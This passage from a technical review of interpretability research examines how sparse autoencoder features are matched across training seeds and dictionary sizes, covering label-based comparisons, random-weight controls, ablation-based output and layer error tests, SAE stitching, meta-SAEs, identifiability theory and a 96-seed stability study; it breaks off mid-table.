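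In the first pair, both labels are accurate and clearly describe the same thing. In the second pair, the second label scores 0.56, which is close to guessing. It barely describes its feature, so the difference between the labels is weak evidence of how the features differ. Paulo and Belrose selected the pairs for their scores. For pairs with a cosine below 0.7, they looked for a high score under seed 1 and a low score under seed 2, to show good features that the other SAE lacks. For pairs above 0.7, they looked for high scores under both. The table therefore can't show how often unmatched features have similar labels. Estimating that would require a random sample of pairs in which both labels score well.

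Gerasimov and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to label the features of a GPT-2 SAE, then compared the labels of stable features with those of unstable ones, which reappear under at most 5% of the other seeds. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar expressions.

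These percentages cover only labels with a detection score above 0.7, which is a weak filter. The test used 14 passages per feature: two with top activations, ten drawn by importance sampling and two drawn at random. If the importance sampling picked only active passages, as seems likely, a judge that always answered "active" would score at least 0.86.

The labels also predict stability fairly well. Gerasimov and colleagues gave 50 labels from each group to GPT-5 as examples, without telling it what the groups were, and asked it to sort another 100. It got 88% right, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

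Half the features in the test set were unstable, but unstable features are much rarer in the dictionary. The labels in the keyword count covered 6,547 stable and 1,020 unstable features. If GPT-5 were wrong about 12% of each group, it would classify 1,684 features as unstable, and 786 of them, nearly half, would actually be stable. The word "substring" is an even weaker sign of instability. It appears in a larger share of the labels for unstable features, but stable features are so much more common that about 740 of them have the word in their labels, compared with about 400 unstable ones.

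### Labels from networks with random weights

The main objection to labels as evidence is that even an untrained network can yield features with convincing labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of them:

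| Version | Change to the trained model |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Random numbers replace all weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | The same, except that the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back are kept |
| Untrained | The weights are those from before training began |
| Control | The weights are kept, but each occurrence of a token enters the model as a new random vector |

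The TopK SAEs had 64 features per dimension, with 32 active on each token. Llama 3.1 70B labelled and tested 100 random features from each SAE. The score was the AUROC for fuzzing, the chance that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three versions with random or untrained weights overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

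The control suggests why random networks do so well. The control network's weights are fully trained, but the same word no longer produces the same input vector each time, and the labels fail. In the random networks, a word always produces the same input vector, so an SAE can find a direction for that word and a language model can label the direction correctly. These labels may describe the text accurately, but they aren't evidence that the network has learned anything.

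Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 for a feature active on one token and about 2.1 for one equally active on eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as would be expected if features there respond to more abstract patterns. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

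Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show a difference between SAEs on trained models and SAEs on random ones, not that the former find nothing more. The effect also depends on model size. The random versions of Pythia-70M scored lower than those of larger models, and Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that label scores did separate trained from random transformers with a single layer. Another reply to the objection is to add a different kind of evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and also found that features from a random model can have high detection scores. But when they compared directions across seeds, a far smaller share of features was stable in the random model than in the trained one, a difference that the label scores had not shown.

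Agreement on single-token labels is therefore weak evidence of shared learning, as are high correlations between single-token features. Comparing the labels with those from a random version of the model would show how many such matches to expect without training.

### Checking features against human judgements and categories

Language models both write and test most labels, so some studies compare their annotations with those of people. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses GPT-4o to describe 100 features for each SAE method, classify what triggers them and score their interpretability, then validates these annotations against human annotators. This check supports using GPT-4o to judge individual features, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4o can tell if two features are the same. The 100 features also come from those that passed filters for activation strength and number of examples, so their average score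 doesn't describe the whole dictionary.

Another approach uses categories that people have already assigned to texts, such as the topic of a news article, instead of labeling the features. If a feature is active mainly on texts from one category, this links it to a concept that did not come from an SAE or language model. Two features from different SAEs can then be compared by the category that each predicts best. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of this approach called sparse probing, which in its strictest form measures how well a single feature predicts a category.

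Gerasimov and colleagues used this test on an SAE they built from the features that reappeared most often across seeds. It scored 0.673, compared with 0.656 for a standard SAE, and its labels also scored slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818). Favouring stable features therefore didn't make the SAE worse at capturing these categories, though the gain was small. These categories are also much coarser than most features, so dozens of features might each predict that a text is about sport without being counterparts.

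### Broad labels and hidden matches

Label-based matching can fail by treating different features as the same, or by missing features that are the same. Broad labels cause the first error. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse a simple model in which one SAE has a general feature that another SAE splits into several parts, each active in different contexts. For example, the first SAE might have one feature for all opening brackets, and the second might have four, for brackets in code, mathematics, lists and citations. Their measure of activation similarity is the cosine between two features' activations over all tokens. Between the general feature and a part that accounts for a fraction m of its total squared activation, it is

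similarity = √m

If the four parts are equal, each has a similarity of 0.5 to the general feature. The parts have a similarity of 0 to each other, because no two are ever active on the same token. Yet a language model could reasonably label all five features "opening brackets". Comparing decoder directions wouldn't reveal the difference either, because all the features share one direction in this model.

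The usual tests might not catch a label that is too broad. Suppose the label "opening brackets" is tested on the feature for brackets in code, using 100 active and 100 inactive passages, and 10 of the inactive ones contain some other kind of opening bracket. The judge gets all the active passages and 90 of the inactive ones right, for a score of 95%. If every inactive passage contained another kind of opening bracket, the score would fall to 50%, which would show that the label is too broad. Paulo and colleagues say that the way inactive passages are chosen for label tests needs improvement.

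The opposite error is to reject a true match because the two labels describe the same feature in different terms. Suppose two SAEs contain an identical feature for the abbreviation "v.", with 70% of its activations in the names of court cases and 30% in sports fixtures. If the strongest activations are all in court cases, a label based on them might be "names of parties in lawsuits". A label based on the whole range might be "abbreviation for versus". A judge who sees only these labels could easily reject the pair.

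Real labels differ in breadth in similar ways. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) lists two features from neighbouring layers of a model that have a similarity of 0.646. One is labelled "brands, names, and initials" and the other "names starting with 'Nik'". They could be a general feature and a specific one, or two similar features, one of which is poorly labelled. The paper warns that its GPT-3.5-written labels are often inaccurate and suggests looking at the tokens that activate a feature most.

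Testing each label on the other feature can reveal matches hidden by different wording. In the example of "v.", the label about lawsuits would lead a judge to accept about 70 of 100 active passages and reject all 100 inactive ones, so it would score 85% on either feature. The label about "versus" would score close to 100% on both. Equal scores suggest a match. But "opening brackets" would also score equally well on each of the four bracket features, so this test needs passages in which only one of the two features is active. If there are many such passages, the features differ, whatever their labels.

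Another option is to have the judge compare the passages directly, without labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that label scores measure a feature only indirectly, because they also depend on how the labels were written. It proposes tests such as intruder detection, in which the judge looks for the one passage that doesn't belong with the others. This test could also be used to match features, by mixing a passage that activates one feature with several that activate the other. A judge could then notice that one bracket comes from a citation and the rest from code, even if both features are labeled "opening brackets".

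## Comparing what features do when they are removed or replaced

A researcher who finds a useful edit with one SAE may want to repeat it with another. Suppose removing one feature makes a vision model ignore printed text in photographs. If the researcher then trains a new SAE on the same layer, a feature with the same label or a similar direction is a natural candidate, but it is useful only if removing it has the same effect on the model.

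To ablate a feature, one subtracts its contribution, zᵢdᵢ, from the activation vector of every token and runs the later layers on the result. This contribution is the feature's activation, zᵢ, times its decoder direction, dᵢ, so ablating two features with the same direction can have different effects. If the features are active on different tokens, ablating them changes the activation vectors of different tokens. They might also be active on the same tokens, but if one is five times as active, ablating it subtracts a vector five times as long.

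*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an extreme case from a toy model with known features. An SAE with deliberately poor settings had a decoder direction whose cosine with a true feature was 0.92, high enough to count as recovering it. But the SAE feature with that direction was never active in 500 samples containing only the true feature, so removing it changed nothing. The same was true of 16 of the other 21 features tested. Still, across this SAE and a good one, higher cosines tended to go with more specific effects (a correlation of 0.66).

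### The output test

Li tested matched pairs of features by comparing their effects. Li used two vision encoders: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and SigLIP, which learns from images with text. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and found each feature's counterpart in each of the other four SAEs by one-to-one matching of decoder directions. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

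Let δ be the change in the encoder's output after removing a feature, and δ′ the change after removing its match instead. The output error is

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

The sums cover every output token of 500 images not used to train the SAEs. The error is 0 when the two removals have identical effects. If removing the match has no effect, the error is 1. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

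| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
| Pairs that pass the output test | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |

The third row counts the pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both exceed the usual threshold of 0.7. No pair below the threshold passed, but many pairs above it failed. At DINOv2 layer 6, only 59% of the pairs above the threshold passed, compared with 79% and 89% in the other two settings. A match rate based on this threshold would therefore overstate how many edits transfer, especially where matches are rare.

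The pattern doesn't depend on choosing 0.25 as the bound. With a bound of 0.1, the pass rates are 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and with 0.5 they are 16%, 46% and 75%.

The differences between settings are harder to explain. DINOv2 layer 6 is earlier in the network, but its SAEs also have far more active features per token, so the low rate may not be due to the layer. Dictionary size probably matters too. On DINOv2 layer 11, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 features, but only 41% passed with 6,144, the setting Li used to develop the test. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features. The SAEs were also trained on only 4,000 images (about a million tokens for DINOv2), repeated about 80 times. Ghosh and colleagues found that match rates on a language model rose with more fresh data, so these pass rates might also rise with more images.

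The same features tend to pass under every seed. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs, accounting for 200 of the 304 passes. If each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, fewer than one of the 640 features would pass all four times on average.

### Controls

Li checked whether pairs could pass without being learned counterparts:

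| Second feature in the pair | Pairs per setting | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| From an SAE whose decoder directions stay random | 3,200 | 0 in every setting |
| From an SAE trained on random tokens with the real covariance | 2,560 | 0 for SigLIP, 1 for DINOv2 layer 11 |
| The match of a different feature in the same SAE | 1,536 | 0 in every setting |

Li did not train SAEs on random tokens for DINOv2 layer 6. The last control, which Li added after seeing the main results, shuffles the matches among trained features. It is the most direct check on the matching because it uses the same SAEs and changes only which features are paired. With their proper matches, these features passed in 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs. Unlike average cosines, the pass rates need no correction for chance.

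Li also planned to test whether passing features keep their meaning, by naming each feature after the type of object that covered most of its activations, using outlines that people had drawn around objects in the images. Li could not carry out the test because more than nine in ten features did not follow any one type of object and so got no name.

### The layer error

The output test is slow because it runs the later layers for every ablation. A faster test compares what the two features contribute at the layer itself. The layer error is calculated from these contributions with the same formula as the output error.

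Let zₜ and yₜ be the activations of the feature and its match on token t, and d and d′ their decoder directions, both of length 1. The squared difference between the two contributions on one token is

‖yₜd′ − zₜd‖² = yₜ² + zₜ² − 2yₜzₜ(d · d′)

Three quantities describe the pair over all tokens:

- c = d · d′, the decoder cosine
- ρ = Σ yₜzₜ / √(Σ yₜ² Σ zₜ²), the cosine between the two lists of activations
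- r = √(Σ yₜ² / Σ zₜ²), the size of the match's activations relative to the feature's

Summing the squared differences over all tokens and dividing by Σ zₜ² gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². It can therefore fall to 0.25 only if cρ is at least √0.75, or about 0.866. Since ρ can't exceed 1, the decoder cosine c must also be at least 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 always fails, even if its activations are perfectly proportional.

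| c | ρ | r | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.18 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.56 | Fails |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.51 | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Just passes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Fails |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Fails |

In the first row, cρ is 0.912, so the error is 2 − 2 × 0.912 = 0.18. In the second row, both cosines are well above the usual threshold of 0.7, but the small differences in direction and activation combine to give a product of only 0.72 and an error of 2 − 2 × 0.72 = 0.56.

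The fourth and fifth rows could describe the same two features compared in opposite orders. The pair just passes if the match is half as strong as the original feature, but fails in the other order, because the match is then twice as strong. The error measures the difference relative to the original feature, so an edit can transfer from one SAE to another but not back. The last row describes two features that have the same direction but are never active on the same token. Their error of 2 is worse than the error of 1 for removing nothing, because ablating the match misses the intended change and adds an unrelated one.

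The formula also limits what we can conclude from earlier match rates. Any feature that Paulo and Belrose counted as shared would fail this test if its decoder cosine was below 0.866, no matter which tokens it is active on.

### Predicting the outcome without running the later layers

Li tried two cheaper ways to predict which pairs pass the output test. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds in the development setting and fixed them before measuring the other three. The layer rule, which Li added after seeing the results, predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. The table gives the number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs, with a simple baseline for comparison:

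| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 304 | 1,057 | 770 |
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |

Both rules classify more than 96% of pairs correctly. For DINOv2 layer 6, this figure overstates how well they work, because predicting that every pair fails would be right 88% of the time. The cosine rule misses 53 of the 304 passing pairs in that layer, or about one in six.

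Directions are therefore a good guide to effects in these SAEs, but only with a decoder threshold much stricter than 0.7. They work well because features from independent training runs that have very similar encoder and decoder directions are usually active on the same tokens. Li deliberately broke this link in the copies that had their encoder directions moved to other features.

Since the layer rule was added late, its advantage could have been due to chance in the first sample. Li checked this by fitting the rule's threshold in the development setting, which gave 0.246, and applying it to 500 new images. The layer rule made 42, 27 and 28 errors, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the cosine rule. A second sample of features gave a similar result. Most of the layer rule's accuracy comes from the activations, since a rule based only on ρ, which ignores the decoder directions, made 41, 57 and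 45 errors on the new images. This may not hold for features with arbitrary directions, because all the pairs were originally matched by decoder direction.

A pair with a low layer error can still differ in its final effects, because later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair at DINOv2 layer 11 had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, measured on a third set of images not used to select the pair. Only one encoder block follows that layer. The two errors agree less closely when more layers follow. Their rank correlation was 0.98 at layer 11 of both encoders and 0.86 at layer 6.

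The choice between the tests depends mainly on how long they take to run. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error took 0.01 seconds per pair and the output test took about 1.1 seconds, not counting the steps they share. Li suggests screening pairs with the layer error and keeping the output test for edits whose final effect matters.

### Matching effects and important effects

If two features pass the output test, removing one has nearly the same effect as removing the other, but that effect may not be important. Li excluded only features whose removal barely changed the output. A feature that reappears under every seed may still not matter for a particular behaviour.

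In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They used crosscoders, a kind of SAE trained on the activations of two models together, to look for features that belong mainly to one of them. These features reappeared in crosscoders trained with different random seeds. But in 100 paired tests, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random change of the same size. A small effect could have gone undetected with 100 tests.

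Reappearing features tend to matter more overall. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the information an SAE needs to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. But this is an average over the dictionary, so it is weak evidence of whether a given feature is involved in a given task.

*PhysSAE* reports the reverse case, in which its measure of how causal effects are localised was stable across networks trained from different seeds, but individual features were not stable across SAE seeds. Both results can hold because two dictionaries could each have a few features responsible for most of an effect without any of those features having a counterpart in the other.

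The output test doesn't apply directly to response-based clusters, because a cluster has no contribution to subtract. One could instead remove the matched SAE feature from the tokens before each target and check whether the model gets worse specifically at predicting the cluster's tokens. The matching rule of Gordon and colleagues doesn't include this step.

### Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one

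Ablation tests whether a feature's counterpart does the same thing. When dictionaries differ in size, researchers can also test whether a feature without a close counterpart adds anything new. Leask did this with SAE stitching, which inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The SAEs were trained on activations from one layer of GPT-2 small and had between 768 and 98,304 features.

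Adding a feature to the smaller SAE should lower the reconstruction error if the feature represents something that SAE lacks. The error should rise if the smaller SAE already covers the pattern, because the reconstruction will then contain it twice. Suppose an activation vector has a component of 10 along some direction, and the smaller SAE reconstructs 9 of it, for a squared error of 1. Adding a feature that contributes another 9 raises the reconstruction to 18 and the squared error to 64.

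Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same work, give the results of adding each feature of a 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature one:

| Highest decoder cosine with the smaller SAE | Features that lower the error | Features that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

A feature without a close counterpart almost always adds information. For example, one such feature is active on "make sure", while its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE is active on words such as "suggest" and "note", and the cosine between them is only 0.35. A close counterpart is a less reliable sign of redundancy, since almost a third of the features above the threshold still lowered the error.

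Bussmann and Leask chose 0.7 because most features switch from lowering the error to raising it at about that point. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose part of an activation vector equals v, the contribution of the new feature, and the smaller SAE reconstructs that part as well as it can with one feature whose direction has a cosine of c with v. Adding the new feature then changes the squared error by

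(2c² − 1) ‖v‖²

This is negative if c is below 1/√2, or about 0.707, and positive if c is above it. The threshold no longer applies if several features of the smaller SAE each cover part of v. For example, four features at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.4 to v, can together reconstruct 4 × 0.4² = 64% of its squared length. This could be why Leask needed a threshold of 0.4 for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B. The right threshold evidently depends on the dictionary, which is another reason to be careful when comparing match rates across studies that all use 0.7.

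Adding all 657 novel features to the 768-feature SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The 1,536-feature SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

### Feature splitting, composition and one-to-one matching

The features above the threshold can't simply be added to the smaller SAE, but they can replace the features they resemble. Leask links a feature in one SAE to a feature in the other if their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, then swaps each connected group as a whole. By adding the novel features and swapping these groups, Leask could turn the 768-feature SAE step by step into one with 12,288 features, and reconstruction improved on average along the way.

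Some groups contain one feature from each SAE, but others show feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several specific features in a larger one. In the discussion of their post, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE that splits into features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-feature SAE. The weekday feature's direction is close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

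This has a large effect on match rates. Suppose the seven day directions all have the same cosine s with each other and the weekday direction is exactly their average. Its cosine with each day is then

c = √((1 + 6s) / 7)

If s is 0.5, c is 0.76, so all seven day features have a match under the best-match rule with a threshold of 0.7. Under one-to-one matching, only one of them can keep that match, and the other six appear to be missing from the smaller SAE. If s is 0, c falls to 0.38 and none of the day features has a match, although the smaller SAE does represent weekdays. The same kind of split can therefore produce a match rate of 100%, 14% or 0% for these seven features.

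Features can also combine, which Leask illustrates with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two active features. A larger SAE might have nine features, one for each combination, and represent it with only one. Since training rewards having few active features, it can favour the nine combinations even though they add no information.

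One-to-one matching can make these two dictionaries look very similar. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and contribute equally, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Each of the six features in the smaller SAE can then be matched to a different partner with a cosine above 0.7, so the match rate is 100% counted from the smaller SAE and 67% counted from the larger one. But no feature means the same thing as its partner, and every pair would fail the layer test because 0.71 is below 0.866. By the rule for swaps, all 15 features belong to one connected group, which better describes how the dictionaries are related.

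Reporting the groups along with the match rate would show splits and combinations. The groups would still depend on a threshold, since a slightly higher one would break up the group of 15 completely.

### Splitting a dictionary into simpler parts

Meta-SAEs look for such combinations within a single dictionary. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activation vectors, so it represents each feature's direction as a sum of a few more basic directions.

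Leask trained a smaller SAE, with 2,304 features, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-feature SAE for GPT-2. On average, four of the smaller SAE's features are active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein activates features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The set for rugby includes features for sports, Ireland and words that begin with R.

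To test whether such parts are informative, Leask gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the feature's own label from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, where guessing would give 20%. The four wrong options came from random features, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough. A harder test would use wrong options similar to the right one, such as another German physicist for an Einstein feature.

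The parts also resemble features that smaller SAEs learn directly from activations. When Leask replaced the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest neighbours from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. This supports the idea that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of features in smaller ones.

The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may contain whatever makes a feature more specific than the sum of its parts. The results show that many features can be split into parts, but they don't show that the parts are more fundamental than the features. Leask draws a similar conclusion and recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The study covers only two language models and no very large SAEs.

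### Replacing one feature with several

If a feature has split in another SAE, no single match can reproduce its effect, but a group of features might. Li therefore tried two replacements in addition to the one-to-one match. The first adds up to eight features of the second SAE one at a time, always choosing the one that brings the total contribution closest to the original. The second uses ridge regression to find a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. The table shows how many of the 2,560 pairs pass the output test with each:

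| Replacement | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matched feature | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight features | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Replacing a feature with a weighted sum of several features from the other seed barely helps. Across the three settings, 3,814 pairs had an encoder or decoder cosine of 0.7 or less, and the weighted sum passed for only 17 of them. At DINOv2 layer 6, the search for up to eight features found none worth adding for 1,953 of the 2,048 such pairs. When a feature in these SAEs has no counterpart, it is usually not just because the feature is split into several in the other seed.

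The test can still miss looser forms of splitting. In the weekday example with a cosine of 0.76, the seven day features together are active on exactly the right tokens, but each adds a somewhat different direction from the weekday feature. Even at the best strength, the layer error is 1 − 0.76², or about 0.43, which is too high to pass. Li's SAEs also had the same number of features within each setting, whereas Leask found splitting between dictionaries of different sizes. Running the same replacements between a small and a large SAE would show how often a group of specific features can reproduce the effect of a general one.

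## Why features fail to match: theory, synthetic data and repeated training

Li found that a feature with no counterpart under another seed usually can't be rebuilt from a group of features either. Two SAEs trained on the same activations may differ because they saw too little data or stopped training too early, in which case longer runs would make them converge. Alternatively, several dictionaries may describe the activations equally well, and then no amount of training would make every run learn the same one.

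### Conditions for agreement

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs learn the same features if four conditions hold. Their theorem compares an SAE trained on N activation vectors with one trained on a random fraction q of them. It measures the distance between the two sets of decoder directions after putting the features in the best order:

distance = minimum over orderings P of ‖D − D′P‖

Each column of D and D′ is a decoder direction, and P reorders the columns. The encoder distance has the same form. Under the four conditions, both distances shrink towards zero as N grows for any fixed q, even one token in a hundred.

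| Condition | Requirement | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective | Both runs use the same architecture, sparsity rule, loss and mix of text | Holds for two seeds, fails for two methods |
| Enough data | The average loss on the sample is close to the average over all text, for every setting of the SAE's weights | Plausible for common features, doubtful for rare ones |
| Successful optimisation | Training gets close to the lowest possible loss on its sample | Doubtful, since nobody knows the lowest possible loss |
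| A unique solution | All SAEs with the lowest loss have the same features, apart from their order | Doubtful |

The proof assumes that every SAE with the lowest possible loss has the same features. Enough data makes the sample a good substitute for all text, and successful optimisation brings both SAEs close to the lowest loss, so they must be close to each other. The theorem doesn't prove that the solution is unique or specify how many tokens are enough.

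The conditions still help explain why features fail to match. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M using the same tokens in the same order, so both runs had the same loss to minimise. If that loss had a unique best solution and both runs had reached it, all their features would have matched, however small the sample. Only 42% did, so either the optimisation was imperfect, the loss had no unique best solution, or both.

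Comparisons between methods don't meet the first condition. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each type of SAE builds in assumptions about how a model represents concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the SAE can detect. Response-based clusters and SAE features have even less in common, because they come from different objectives and different models. The theorem gives no reason to expect a match rate near 100% between them, so 50.8% doesn't fall short of a theoretical target.

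### Matchings that agree on weak partners

Under the same conditions, the encoder and decoder matchings also come to agree, provided the best matching beats all others by a fixed margin. However, they can agree even when few features are closely aligned, because a matching only pairs each feature with the best partner available. If a feature has a cosine of 0.3 with one candidate and about 0 with the rest, in both the encoder and decoder directions, both matchings will probably pair it with that candidate.

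The experiments contain many such pairs. For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 5 million tokens, the two matchings agreed on most features, but the mean matched decoder cosine with the 500-million-token reference was only 0.454. The results for two other language models show how much depends on the threshold, which applies to both cosines:

| Model and SAE type | Fresh tokens | Matchings agree | Shared at 0.3 | Shared at 0.5 | Shared at 0.7 |
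|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 5 million | 70% | 33% | 23% | 19% |
| | 50 million | 82% | 62% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 5 million | 66% | 34% | 7% | 1% |
| | 50 million | 85% | 73% | 49% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 5 million | 74% | 48% | 30% | 24% |
| | 50 million | 80% | 66% | 42% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 5 million | 47% | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| | 50 million | 69% | 62% | 38% | 15% |

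More data raises every figure, as expected if a shortage of data explains part of the disagreement. The ranking of SAE types can change with the threshold. On Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE shares more features with its reference than the ReLU SAE at a threshold of 0.5, but fewer at 0.7. Some of the agreement between matchings at 5 million tokens may come from the starting weights, which the SAEs in each pair probably shared.

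### When a dictionary is unique

Song and colleagues use an older result about sparse sums to argue that a unique solution is possible. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition for *k* active features if no two different combinations of at most *k* features add up to the same vector. With a suitable set of examples, only one such dictionary can then reproduce all of them exactly with *k* features each, apart from the order and scale of its directions. For a dictionary of *n* features, the theorem uses this many examples:

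k × C(n, k)²

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *n*. Song and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic vectors of 8 numbers, each the sum of 3 of 16 known features. The formula gives 3 × 560², or 940,800 examples. The test used only 50,000, but TopK SAEs still recovered the features well, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.97 between learned and true directions.

For an SAE with 16,384 features and 64 active per token, the formula gives a number with more than 360 digits. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve, so it shows that a large dictionary can be unique in principle but doesn't guarantee that a trained one is. On language model activations, the mean cosine similarity between TopK SAEs from different seeds was about 0.80.

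Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63 in the synthetic test. This is hardly better than chance, because two sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score roughly 0.6. On GPT-2 the order was reversed, and L1 SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. One reason may be that the TopK SAEs in the synthetic test had the correct number of features and the correct *k*, which nobody knows for a language model.

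### Two descriptions of one plane

A small example shows how two dictionaries can be equally good. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Another uses d₃ = (0.71, 0.71) and d₄ = (0.71, −0.71), which lie at 45 degrees to the first pair. Both can represent the vector (3, 1) exactly with two active features:

3d₁ + d₂ = 2.83d₃ + 1.41d₄ = (3, 1)

TopK training with *k* = 2 does not favour either SAE's set of directions over the other. Both sets span the same plane, but each direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. All of them therefore count as matches at a threshold of 0.7 and none at 0.75.

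An L1 penalty does differ between the two SAEs. The activations for (3, 1) add up to 4 in the first SAE and 4.24 in the second, while those for (2, 2) add up to 4 in the first and 2.83 in the second. The penalty therefore favours directions along which many data vectors lie. This could help explain why L1 SAEs agree more across seeds on GPT-2.

Fixing the dictionary doesn't always determine the activations. An SAE that contained all four directions could also write (3, 1) as 2d₁ + 1.41d₃. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. A perfect match between decoder directions therefore doesn't guarantee a match between activations, even if both SAEs are equally accurate.

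Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the activations are nearly unique. The main one concerns the features active on any two inputs that actually occur. For every vector z of weights on those features,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. This requires the features to be nearly at right angles. It fails for d₁ and d₃, since d₁ − d₃ has a squared length of 0.59, while the weights 1 and −1 have a squared length of 2. The inequality then holds only if δ is at least 0.71. The data must also combine features in varied ways, because an SAE can't separate two features that always appear together. Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE to fit these conditions better, for example by allowing negative activations, and report lower reconstruction error and more consistent results across runs.

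### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

A comparison of two SAEs can't tell a feature that nearly always returns from one that happened to return once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. Every SAE saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. With one SAE as the anchor, they estimated the reappearance probability of each of its features:

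p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction whose cosine with dᵢ is at least 0.7) / 95

A stable feature has a match in at least 91 of the other 95 SAEs, and an unstable one in at most 4. If the seeds are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of p̂ᵢ is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 95), or about 0.05.

The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, which is also the average match rate between the anchor and another seed under the best-match rule. This average includes many features that reappear in almost every SAE and a smaller group that reappears in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues say that relatively few features lie between these groups, but by their definitions 52% were stable and 10% unstable, which leaves 38% in between. For the mean to be 0.75, those 38% must reappear in roughly 60% of the SAEs on average.

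The same measurement for other types of SAE, also with 16,384 features on layer 7, gave these results:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
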